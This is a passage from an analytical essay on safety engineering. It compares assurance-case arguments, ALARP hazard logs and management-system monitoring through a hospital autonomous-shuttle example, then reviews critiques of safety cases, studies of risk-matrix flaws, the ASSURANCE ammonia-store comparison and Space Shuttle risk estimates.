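- **The software changed.** *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test miles support a reliability claim only if the vehicle ran the same version of the software. At the pace of normal service, 200,000 km takes nearly five months. If the monthly updates continued during testing, version 4.2 drove only about 42,000 km of it, and the bound rises to about 7 injuries per 100,000 km, or 36 a year. Reliability often improves from one version to the next, but it does not have to, so each version needs some road testing of its own.
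- **The kilometres were not independent.** The shuttles drove the same loop 50,000 times. A shuttle that passed a certain hedge safely on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday, and the second pass adds little. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates how much confidence an assessor may still have after doubting that successive miles are independent.
- **There were safety drivers.** A clean record shows that the shuttle and the driver together injured nobody. Whenever a driver took over, the developer has to work out what the shuttle would have done alone.

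### The hazard log and the £300,000 sensor

A safety manager who works in the risk-management form starts from the same pedestrian, but writes a log entry instead of a branch.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Person walks into a shuttle's path from behind a parked vehicle |
| Possible causes of harm | Late detection; shuttle fails to slow down; wet road |
| Harm | Shuttle strikes the person, who may die |
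| Risk before controls | Severity: catastrophic. Likelihood: occasional |
| Controls | 10 km/h beside parked vehicles, 8 km/h in rain; one of the two ambulance bays moved away from the loop |
| Evidence | 300 track trials; wet braking tests |
| Residual risk | Severity: catastrophic. Likelihood: remote (estimated at 0.01 deaths a year for the fleet) |
| Further control considered | Extra radar on every shuttle, £300,000 |
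| Owner | Campus transport manager |
| Status | Open until the hospital decides about the radar |

The ambulance bay is an example of what this form does well. A hospital trying to reduce the risk asks where ambulances park, and finds that it can move one bay for the price of some paint but has to keep the other beside the emergency entrance. A developer defending a claim about its shuttle has no particular reason to ask.

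The remaining question is whether the hospital must buy the radar. It would last ten years and halve the fatality rate of 0.01 a year, so it would avert

$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 0.05$ deaths

At £2 million per death averted, the benefit is £100,000. The radar costs £300,000, three times as much. Under the ALARP test, the hospital must therefore buy the radar if the disproportion factor is 3 or more, and may leave it out otherwise.

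The HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry two rules of thumb, a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and up to 3 for workers, which fall on either side of that line. Both patients and porters are on the loop. If 5,000 people use the campus regularly, the average risk to each is 1 in 500,000 a year, which is low, so the hospital could defend a factor of 2. A nurses' union might ask for 3 because porters cross the loop forty times a day.

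The benefit is uncertain as well. Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the calculation.

| Change | Benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | £100,000 | 3.0 |
| Discount future benefits at 1.5 percent a year | £92,000 | 3.3 |
| Value a death at £2,264,000 | £113,000 | 2.7 |
| Also count half a permanently incapacitating injury averted over the ten years | £204,000 | 1.5 |
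| Fatality rate three times higher | £300,000 | 1.0 |
| Fatality rate three times lower | £33,000 | 9.0 |

HSE recommends the discount rate for health and safety benefits. The higher value for a death is from HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, in 2025 prices. For a hospital that has chosen a factor of exactly 3, applying the discount rate alone would justify leaving the radar out, while using the higher value for a death alone would require fitting it. The injury row uses a 2003 value of £207,200 from HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. Under the checklist, duty holders should count every injury that a measure would prevent, and a hospital that counts only deaths would wrongly conclude that a factor of 2 lets it leave the radar out.

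The last two rows are the most worrying. The HSE warns that the inputs to these calculations can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. A duty holder whose ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that has no compelling case, unless it has already used the extreme value. A ratio of 3 is only 1.5 times a disproportion factor of 2, so the hospital would have to show that its estimate of 0.01 deaths a year is already cautious. It may be, since 500,000 km of driving a year would cause about 0.0015 deaths at the average rate for British urban roads, and the radar would then cost about 20 times its benefit. But to use that rate, the hospital would need a reason to think that its shuttles are as safe as ordinary traffic. That is the top claim of the argument, and the test record could not establish it.

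The budget for preventing a very unlikely accident is small even when the accident would be terrible. The checklist's example is a chemical plant explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year. Eliminating that risk for 25 years is worth £9,283, and even with a factor of 10 the company would have to spend only about £93,000.

The HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis on its own is not an ALARP case, and that nobody may use one to avoid established good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. If other shuttle operators routinely fitted the radar, the hospital would have to fit it too or show that its own measures were at least as effective. The hospital also couldn't use a tight budget as a reason to leave the radar out, at least if its regulator took the same view as the ONR, which ignores a duty holder's ability to pay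 when it judges whether nuclear risks are ALARP.

### Eight hard stops in three days

When the assurance case is part of a safety management system, the hospital accepts that next month's software may be worse than this month's and asks how soon it would find out. Injuries are too rare to reveal the change, because even at the upper bound on the injury rate from the tests, the shuttles would probably go a month without one. The transport manager therefore counts hard stops, in which a shuttle brakes sharply enough to throw a standing passenger off balance. The usual rate is 1.2 per 1,000 km.

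Suppose that an update raises the true rate to 2.0. In three days the shuttles drive about 4,100 km, and the manager counts 8 hard stops where she would normally expect 5. She can't be sure from this count that the rate has changed, because if hard stops occur independently, she would see 8 or more about one time in eight even without a change.

She could set an alarm at 8 stops in three days. A year has about 120 three-day periods, so she would get about 15 false alarms from software that was no worse than before. She could set the alarm higher or wait for more data, but then a bad update would stay on the road longer.

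| Alarm rule | False alarms if nothing has changed | Chance of catching the rise in one period |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more hard stops in three days | About 15 a year | 57 percent |
| 12 or more in three days | About one every two years | 13 percent |
| 67 or more in a month | About one every seven years | 97 percent |

The monthly rule looks best, but it produces a result only after the shuttles have driven nearly 42,000 km with the faulty software, when the next version is about to arrive and the count has to start again. With the rule of 12 stops, the manager would wait 24 days on average. With the rule of 8, she would wait about five days, but her staff would spend much of the year investigating false alarms, and people who have investigated fourteen of them tend to respond more slowly to the next alarm.

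A sensible manager would set separate thresholds for investigating the update and for reversing it. At eight stops, she could watch the eight video clips, which would take less than an hour and teach her much more than the count. If six of the clips show a shuttle braking late beside the ambulance bay, she has found the problem. If they show shuttles stopping early and properly for people the old software detected late, the update may be an improvement, though not for standing passengers. At 12 stops, she could return to the old version.

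The hospital could also try each update on two shuttles first, which would expose fewer people to a bad one. But two shuttles drive only about 820 km in three days, so the manager would have to distinguish an expected count of one hard stop from an expected count of 1.5.

These choices have little to do with version 4.2. An auditor would ask who chose the threshold, whether anyone watched the clips, and whether the manager can take the shuttles off the road without asking permission. Records showing that someone responded to the alarms are better evidence on these points than a clean test record.

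### The supplier changes the camera

Suppose that, after the hospital has approved the service, the camera supplier switches to a cheaper image sensor. The supplier keeps the same part number because it considers the two cameras equivalent. They are equivalent in daylight, but at dusk a shuttle with the new camera takes half a second longer to detect a person in dark clothing. The workshop fits the new camera to one shuttle after a minor collision, and will fit more as the old ones fail.

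The extra half second brings the delay before braking to a full second, so the shuttle now needs 3.7 metres to stop from 10 km/h, but the branch about the ambulance allows only 3. Nobody would find the problem by rereading the argument, because the top claim names a software version, a route and a speed limit, and all three are still correct. A more careful writer would have listed the camera as part of the context, but its part number hasn't changed, so that entry would still match too. Once somebody tells the developer's engineers about the new sensor, they can use the argument to trace every step that depends on the camera, and repeat the trials at dusk. They also have to decide how many of the old test miles still count.

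The hazard log already lists late detection as a cause, so the safety manager knows which row to reopen. Until then, the row is still graded "remote". If the hospital reviews its log once a year, eleven months could pass before anyone checks the row, and the reviewers may not know about the new camera. The campus transport manager, who owns the row, would have to grade the risk again, and whoever accepted the residual risk would have to accept it again or refuse. The hospital would also have to reconsider the radar. If the cameras eventually raise the fatality rate from 0.01 to 0.015 a year, the benefit becomes £150,000 and the ratio falls to 2, so the hospital would have to buy the radar even at the lower factor.

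The management system offers the best chance of learning early that a part has changed, because it involves people who may never have seen the argument or the log. The hospital's purchasing officer can require the supplier, by contract, to announce any change inside a part. A mechanic who has been told that labels matter can report a different one. The transport manager can then keep the shuttle off the evening service until the engineers have repeated their trials.

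If the supplier says nothing and the label is the same, only the monitoring could catch the change, and it would probably fail. One shuttle in ten has the new camera, and perhaps a tenth of its driving is at dusk, so it covers about 41 km at dusk in three days. Even if hard stops became ten times as common over that distance, they would add less than half a stop to the usual five. Worse, a sufficiently bad camera would improve the hospital's figures until somebody was hurt, because a shuttle brakes hard when it detects a person late but doesn't brake when it fails to detect them at all.

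### What would refute each claim

Injuries would be stronger evidence against some of the three top claims than against others. At the benchmark rate, the fleet would injure somebody in about one year out of five, so a single injury in the first year is weak evidence against the argument's claim. Two would be stronger evidence, because that would happen in only about 2 percent of years. Neither outcome would refute the risk-management claim if the injuries came from a hazard the hospital had found, reduced as far as it reasonably could, and accepted. If nobody answers the alarms, the management-system claim can be false even in a year with no injuries.

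| Form | Top claim for the shuttles | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Running version 4.2 on the campus loop at no more than 20 km/h, the shuttles injure people no more often than average traffic on urban roads | An injury rate clearly above about 0.04 per 100,000 km. A failure to stop for a wheelchair user in trials would break a step of the argument without proving the claim false |
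| Risk management | The hospital has found the hazards of the service and reduced the risks as low as reasonably practicable | A foreseeable hazard missing from the log, or a rejected precaution, such as the radar, whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to its benefit |
| Management system | The hospital can keep the service safe as software, parts and staff change | A change such as the new camera that passes through purchasing and the workshop without review, or a run of alarms that nobody investigated |

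## Does writing out the argument expose weaknesses or hide them?

In the shuttle example, a reviewer could ask about wet roads because the developer had written down why trials on a dry track were relevant to the hospital's loop. Defenders of written arguments expect this to be the usual result, since people can check reasoning they can read. Critics expect that a developer who wants approval will look for evidence that the shuttle is safe and give the reviewer a tidy diagram in which each box supports the one above it. The reviewer may then become more confident without having learned anything that justifies it.

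### Leveson's criticism

MIT professor Nancy Leveson writes in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that engineers can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is. She blames confirmation bias, which Rushby also wanted to counter, and expects it whenever engineers set out to prove that a system is safe. She concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety.

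She also objects to cases that engineers write after finishing the design. A 2020 paper that she summarises in *Nancy's White Papers* covers the difficulties of assuring safety at that stage. By then a serious flaw is expensive to correct, so the team has a reason to explain it away. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

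Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from a model of who or what controls the system. The engineers state the constraints that must hold to prevent an accident, then look for scenarios that would violate them. At the swimming pool, one constraint might be that the pump never runs while a drain cover is off. It would be violated if a cleaner took the cover off after the morning check and the manager, relying on the log, switched on the pump. An analysis of component failures could miss this scenario because nothing has broken.

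According to Leveson, STPA found so many ways for a new missile defence system to launch by accident that its deployment and testing were delayed by six months. She also lists causes of accidents on a Japanese cargo spacecraft that STPA found and fault tree analysis did not. But both examples are about finding hazards. A team could find them with STPA and then use GSN to explain what it did about each one. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani bring the two methods together in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*. Leveson also says in her slides that the Nimrod inquiry blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases, whereas Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented it.

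### The defenders' replies

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the complaint about timing because it assumes that developers only write a case at the end. Under the York and Adelard methods, developers were already supposed to build the case alongside the system. This is a good defence of the methods, but Leveson was also criticising what companies do. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues observe that the safety literature repeatedly recommends starting early, but that companies rarely do.

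Habli and colleagues take the criticism about confirmation bias more seriously and call it credible. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that researchers have shown that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

One defence is to make searching for problems part of the standard an argument must meet. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) calls an argument compelling only if it is *indefeasible*, meaning that people have considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change their assessment. An author who has looked only for support hasn't met this standard. But nobody can be sure what new information might turn up, so a biased author could sincerely believe that nothing is left to find.

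Another reply is that bias affects every kind of assessment. Engineers argued about this in February 2014 on a system safety mailing list, in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. Leveson wrote that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because engineers follow it and do not select what to tell the regulator. Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked why, if the bias was such a big problem, the people who approve civil aircraft designs didn't suffer from it too. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that presented the same cases for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and saw no sign of a systematic bias.

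Leveson's claim seems too strong. A standard can require a team to hold a workshop on hazards, but the participants still decide which hazards are credible. She is right that a fixed list of tests makes it harder to leave out an awkward one. The replies come from experienced people, but they are impressions, and assessors who shared a bias would struggle to notice it.

Matthew Squair, another engineer in the 2014 thread, said he would trust safety cases more if people with no stake in the system reviewed them pitilessly, and more still if each case argued that the system was *unsafe*.

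### Fallacies in three real arguments

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for bad reasoning in real cases. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-experts could follow. One concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. Another covered all of Europe's managed airspace, and the third covered a store for radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a combined list.

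| Argument | What the reviewers read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Whole European airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste store | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The most common fault in the first argument was support that was irrelevant to the claim. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of the four statements under it said only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The airspace argument covered each region separately and left out aircraft passing from one region's controllers to the next.

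These results give some support to both sides. The arguments contained fallacies even though professional organisations had written them out. But two outsiders found the flaws by reading, which they could do because the reasoning was on the page. The waste store's argument had by far the fewest fallacies per page and was the only one the reviewers read as text. Three arguments from different fields are too few to show that GSN caused the difference, and the same flaw may also be easier to see in a diagram.

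The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Judging by the totals, they agreed on only 4 of the 29 fallacies in the first argument. Some of this disagreement arose because 15 of the 29 were repetitions of a single bad inference, which reviewer A stopped marking after the first few. But they agreed on none of the 13 fallacies of other types. An explicit argument can therefore be checked, but the result depends heavily on who checks it.

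The bias that worries Leveson is hard to detect in this way. A reader can see that a statement is irrelevant, but can't see a bad test result that the author left out. Greenwell and colleagues used their findings and five general lists of fallacies to compile a list of 33 fallacies that reviewers of safety arguments should look for. They included ignoring available counter-evidence, but excluded wishful thinking because an author is very unlikely to put it in writing.

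The study also judged only the reasoning. A system can be acceptably safe even when the argument for it has many flaws, as a message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* points out. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would look for fallacies with and without the list. Such trials can show whether a checklist helps people review written arguments, but not whether they would have done better or worse without a written argument.

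### What nine practitioners said

Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine people with experience of safety-critical software, including two developers, two safety analysts and two assessors from an American federal agency. Seven said that the clear structure of an assurance case helps developers and assessors communicate. Three, including both developers, said that it makes a team think about safety more rigorously. One analyst said that writing down the reasoning makes people notice an assumption and ask whether they have evidence for it.

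Some of the nine also worried that a developer might overlook or omit part of the safety argument, a danger that Cheng and colleagues connect with confirmation bias and conflicts of interest. In a follow-up survey, this ranked sixth in importance out of seven problems. The most important was that large cases are hard to navigate and understand. A reviewer who gets lost in a large case will miss flaws whatever the author's motives were. One of the assessors praised the diagrams as really easy to understand at a high level. This helps when the argument is good, but critics expect it to make bad arguments persuasive too.

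The researchers invited 45 people, mostly through personal contacts and conferences, and nine took part. Those nine may like assurance cases more than most engineers do. They gave their opinions, and nobody checked whether their cases had revealed any hazards.

### Putting a number on confidence

Several researchers have proposed methods for calculating confidence in the top claim from an assessor's confidence in each piece of evidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of these methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. Nine of the methods gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable.

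In a test on an argument that covered 21 hazards, one method rated the support for the top claim at 0.80 when every hazard had reasonable evidence. Replacing the evidence for one hazard with almost worthless evidence lowered the rating only to 0.77. Describing 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard then lowered it to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

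A plain average shows how good evidence can mask bad evidence. Suppose that 19 of a pool's 20 hazards each score 0.8 and the drain scores 0.05. The average is

$(19 \times 0.8 + 0.05)/20 \approx 0.76$

This looks acceptable, although the drain may drown somebody.

In the published example of another method, the assessor was 85 percent confident that the list of hazards was complete, and the method gave 89 percent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence in the list to 0.1 percent, the method still gave 86 percent. Here the written argument exposes a weakness that the final figure hides, because a reader of the argument can at least see that it relies on the list and ask where the list came from.

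The evidence for the methods is weak. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale. The method's results typically differed from the students' ratings by 0.7 to 1.1 points, and the students differed from their own earlier ratings by about as much. The experimenters had also used the students' ratings to set the method's parameters, which makes the agreement less impressive. Another team asked 21 safety experts whether its method would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed, but the experts had only seen a presentation and had no data on how well the method worked.

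### An assurance case alongside a standard

Researchers at York compared an assurance case for an aircraft braking system with compliance with a prescriptive standard and found the two approaches complementary, though much of the dispute assumes that a regulator must choose between them. The finding is plausible because a standard can make developers carry out certain tests whether or not they expect good results, which meets part of Leveson's objection, and an argument can then explain why the results matter for the brakes. But a comparison on one system can't show which approach would miss fewer hazards in general.

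### Hawkins's method, step by step

Habli and colleagues collected weaknesses other researchers had reported in safety cases. People confuse the case with the report that summarises it and disagree about what a safety case is. Regulators can struggle to fit cases into their other rules. Training is often insufficient, and developers and assessors may not be equally skilled. Authors and reviewers have biases, inspection is too weak, and researchers have seldom tested whether cases work.

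Hawkins designed his 2025 method to address confirmation bias, assurance cases written after the design, and assurance cases that are only paperwork. He illustrates its six stages with an insulin pump.

In stage 1, the developers write one level of the argument. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and below it are claims about the three hazards in the log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The developers treat all of this as a proposal that may be wrong.

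In stage 2, the people making the argument challenge it themselves before adding any more detail. In stage 3, they choose a response to each challenge. They can rebut it, change the system or the argument, give reasons for confidence, rely on the people who operate the system, or monitor for signs of trouble. In stage 4, they carry out the responses.

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump that the factory makes | A confidence argument about the engineers who wrote the document, how others reviewed it and how the company manages it |
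| Users may modify their pumps | A rebuttal: tests before release show that the pumps are tamper-proof |
| People may not use the pump as the guide describes | An operational argument that relies on training and audits |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | A confidence argument about how the team looked for hazards, and a way for users to report new ones |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions | A new hazard in the log and a new claim in the argument |

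The developers then return to stage 1 for the next level of detail, and repeat the cycle until evidence supports every claim. They record the challenges they have defeated outside the main diagram, so that a later reader can see what they considered. In stage 5, which can take place at the end of any cycle, people who did not work on the case review it. In stage 6, the organisation watches for evidence against the case and updates it when the pump or its use changes.

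This is a good answer to the complaint about timing, because a challenge in the first cycle can still change the design. It is a weaker answer to confirmation bias, because in stage 2 the people who wrote the argument also look for its flaws, and they may choose challenges they already know how to answer. A published list, such as the one in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), might help them think of less comfortable ones.

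The example also shows how an omitted hazard can go unnoticed. The insulin pump in the 2011 paper on confidence arguments, which Hawkins co-wrote, had five hazards, including electric shock. The 2025 example ends with four, and electric shock is not among them. Hawkins was simplifying, so this does not mean anyone missed a hazard on a real pump. But a reader who had never thought of electric shock would see nothing wrong. The developers did ask whether the log was complete, and they answered by describing the careful process that produced it.

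Hawkins says that he still has to validate the method on more complex examples, and that independent developers need to assess whether they can use it.

### How to settle the question

Habli and colleagues say the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. The main study of whether safety cases work relied on interviews and a review of earlier publications, which contained very little systematic research. Evidence is also poor for most other safety activities, so Habli and colleagues think the useful question is whether a safety case does more good than its alternatives, and under what conditions.

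They sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well engineers understood the ways software failures could cause hazards. They would also count the safety events that software caused over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes very little difference for the wheel brakes of a conventional airliner, but reduces events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself, because engineers have less experience with such aircraft.

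Counting events would take a long time. If safety cases reduced events by 30 percent, researchers would need about 150 events among projects without safety cases, and a similar amount of operation among projects with them, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Habli and colleagues also doubt that managers would pay for the same assurance work twice, and they expect case studies of single projects to be more practical.

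An experiment with planted faults would be quicker. Researchers could take the documents for a real system and add faults, such as an irrelevant test, a missing hazard and a result from the wrong software version. They would randomly assign assessors to receive the evidence with a written argument, with a hazard log or with neither. They would tell some assessors in each group to show that the system was unsafe, and give everyone the same amount of time. The researchers would count the faults each assessor found and ask how confident each assessor was that the system was safe.

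The defenders would be right about review if the assessors with the argument found more faults than the others, while the critics would be right that structure persuades if those assessors found no more faults but were more confident. If assessors find half the faults without an argument and 65 percent with one, the experiment would need about 170 people in each group when each assessor looks for a single fault. With ten faults per assessor it would need fewer people, but more than a tenth as many, because a careful assessor tends to find several.

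The experiment would not measure the benefit that the developers in Cheng's study reported, which comes from writing the argument. To test for that benefit, researchers would have to give several teams the same unfinished design, ask some to write an argument as they worked and others to use STPA or keep a hazard log, and count the known hazards each team missed.

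## Are risk estimates sound enough to support the conclusion?

To decide about the extra radar, the hospital in the shuttle example had to estimate how many people its shuttles would kill, and a threefold error could reverse the decision. A duty holder that claims to have reduced its risks to an acceptable level always relies on judgements like this about how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. If those judgements are badly wrong, it may have accepted a risk that it should have reduced, however carefully it kept the hazard log. Defenders of the risk-management form admit that the estimates are inexact, but they disagree with critics about how large the errors are and how often they change a decision.

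### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams separately analysed the same ammonia store in the ASSURANCE project. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, pipelines, and places to load and unload ships and trucks. The teams came from organisations with long experience of risk analysis, including the HSE, and they were given the same documents and site visit. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results. Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen, while the seventh only counted how many independent failures it would take to cause one.

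After the first round, the teams agreed on some common assumptions and calculated again.

| Accident | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year | Highest divided by lowest | The same ratio in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 | 6 |
| Failure at the truck unloading arm | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 270 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
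| Failure at the ship unloading arm | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 170 | 1,400 | 615 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 4.3 million | 150 | 3,100 |

The lowest estimate for the pipe is easy to reproduce. The team took a published rate of one failure per 10 million metres of pipe per year, counted 100 metres of pipe, and assumed that the pipe was in use for only 20 of the 8,760 hours in a year:

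$10^{-7} \times 100 \times 20/8760 \approx 2 \times 10^{-8}$

The team with the highest estimate counted only 10 metres, but assumed 8,000 hours of use and thought that external damage was the main danger. Other teams counted 800 or 900 metres. In the second round all the teams used 10 metres and 8,000 hours, and most of the disagreement disappeared. Better contact with the plant's staff would probably have prevented it.

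The truck unloading arm was harder to assess. One team divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published failure rates existed only for the first, so the team had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Excluding that team's estimate, the highest estimate in the second round was about 40 times the lowest.

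Lauridsen and colleagues say that the common assumptions reduced the spread to a factor of 10 to 100, except at the truck unloading arm. This understates the remaining spread, since their figures for the ship unloading arm and the truck's tank still differ by more than a factor of 100. The spread for the truck's tank grew because one team's estimate rose more than six-hundredfold between the rounds.

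The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. One team estimated that if a pressurised tank burst in unfavourable weather, the ammonia could still kill 1 percent of people 570 metres away, while another put that distance at 3,800 metres. These estimates would lead a planner to very different decisions about where to allow houses. For the refrigerated tank, much of the disagreement came from how the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture". Some assumed that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one that 40 percent of the roof had broken.

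Lauridsen and colleagues think the definition of the accident and the analysts' assumptions are probably the largest source of uncertainty, and they want safety reports to state both clearly. Defenders of written arguments ask for something similar. A regulator who sees only "1 in 50 million" can't tell that the figure depends on 20 hours of use a year.

### How a matrix can reverse two risks

Many hazard logs avoid such figures by grading likelihood and severity on a grid called a risk matrix. Cox (2008) observed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that national and international standards had encouraged organisations to adopt these grids, although little rigorous research had tested whether they improve decisions.

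Suppose the swimming pool's operator calls an accident "unlikely" if its chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, and "occasional" if it is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. An accident that harms between 1 and 10 people is "marginal", and one that harms between 10 and 100 is "critical". An accident that is both occasional and critical is a high risk, one that is both unlikely and marginal is a low risk, and the other two combinations are medium risks.

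| Hazard | Chance per year | People injured | Expected injuries per year | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of chlorine gas | 0.009 | 90 | 0.81 | Unlikely and critical: medium |
| Collapse of poolside seating | 0.011 | 11 | 0.12 | Occasional and critical: high |

The operator would deal with the seating first, although the expected harm from the chlorine is nearly seven times as great. The two probabilities are almost the same but fall on opposite sides of a boundary, while 11 and 90 injuries get the same grade. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, a 2021 paper, repeats Cox's example about leaking fuel, which shows the same kind of reversal.

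This grid never grades a smaller risk high and a larger one low, because every high risk amounts to at least 0.1 expected injuries a year and every low risk to at most 0.1. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's theorem about when the grades agree with a numerical ranking. But the medium grade here covers everything from 0.01 to 1 expected injury a year, and managers are most likely to need help choosing between risks in that range.

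The operator can also change a grade by dividing a hazard. Suppose another accident has a chance of 0.03 a year and would injure 20 people, which makes it a high risk. If the log lists four causes separately, each with a chance of 0.0075, it contains four medium risks instead of one high risk, even though nothing at the pool has changed.

Words such as "remote" and "improbable" are ambiguous even without a grid. The ASSURANCE teams meant different things by "likely event" and "catastrophic event", and several changed their definitions from one project to the next.

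### What NASA thought the Space Shuttle's risk was

The Space Shuttle is a rare case where risk estimates can be compared with a long record of flights. NASA flew it 135 times and lost two vehicles with their crews, Challenger in 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. The table combines figures from his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* with figures collected by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

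| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| Consultants using engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Another consultant using more data on past failures, 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| NASA's managers, as Feynman found after the Challenger accident | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, as Feynman found | About 1 in 100 |
| NASA's partial analyses, 1995 and 1998 | 1 in 131 and 1 in 234 |
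| NASA's full analyses, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| NASA's later estimate for the first flight, made with hindsight | 1 in 12 |
| Losses over the whole programme | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

Two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk between about 1 in 19 and 1 in 560 per flight, a range that includes the engineers' figure. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of shuttle operations, later told the Los Angeles Times that the agency's estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000. Even at that risk, the chance of two or more losses would have been only about 1 in 11,000.

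Feynman explains part of the error. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius, and an experiment suggested that a ring would not fail until the erosion was a full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had never meant the rings to erode. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three.

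NASA's hindsight estimates come from a model that analysts built after both accidents and adjusted to represent the Shuttle at earlier dates. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents had revealed its main causes. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, to comply with a workplace safety directive, more debris struck the vehicle and the estimated risk rose by about 80 percent.

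The hindsight figures also need caution. A 2011 news report copied on the website collectSPACE put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Benjamin and colleagues put it at 1 in 12 for the first flight. NASA completed 24 flights without a loss, but with either starting figure, the chance of doing so was less than 10 percent. NASA may have been lucky, but the analysts also knew how both vehicles had been lost and may have given those causes too much weight.

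Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before the Challenger accident the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown. The difference came from dangers that engineers knew about but had underestimated. They knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident. The data-based estimate of 1 in 35 was available three years before the accident, and it was closer to the hindsight figure than what NASA's managers believed. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that NASA would have done better without numerical risk estimates.

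### Ranking, margins and the search for hazards

Defenders of risk estimates often say that a manager mainly needs to know which risks are largest. The ASSURANCE results give this defence some support. Of the six teams that calculated frequencies, four ranked the ship unloading arm first, and all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. The team that counted failures ranked the rupture among the most likely, but it had not judged how good each safeguard was. But the agreement among the six was fragile. In the second round, one of them moved the rupture from the least likely of 11 accidents to the fourth most likely.

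A ranking is more secure when both options act on the same risk, because any error in the size of that risk affects them equally. If moving an ambulance bay would prevent 30 percent of the shuttles' collisions and the radar would prevent 50 percent, the radar prevents more collisions whatever the true number is. But the hospital can't tell from these percentages whether the radar is worth £300,000, because the ALARP test depends on the absolute amount of harm prevented.

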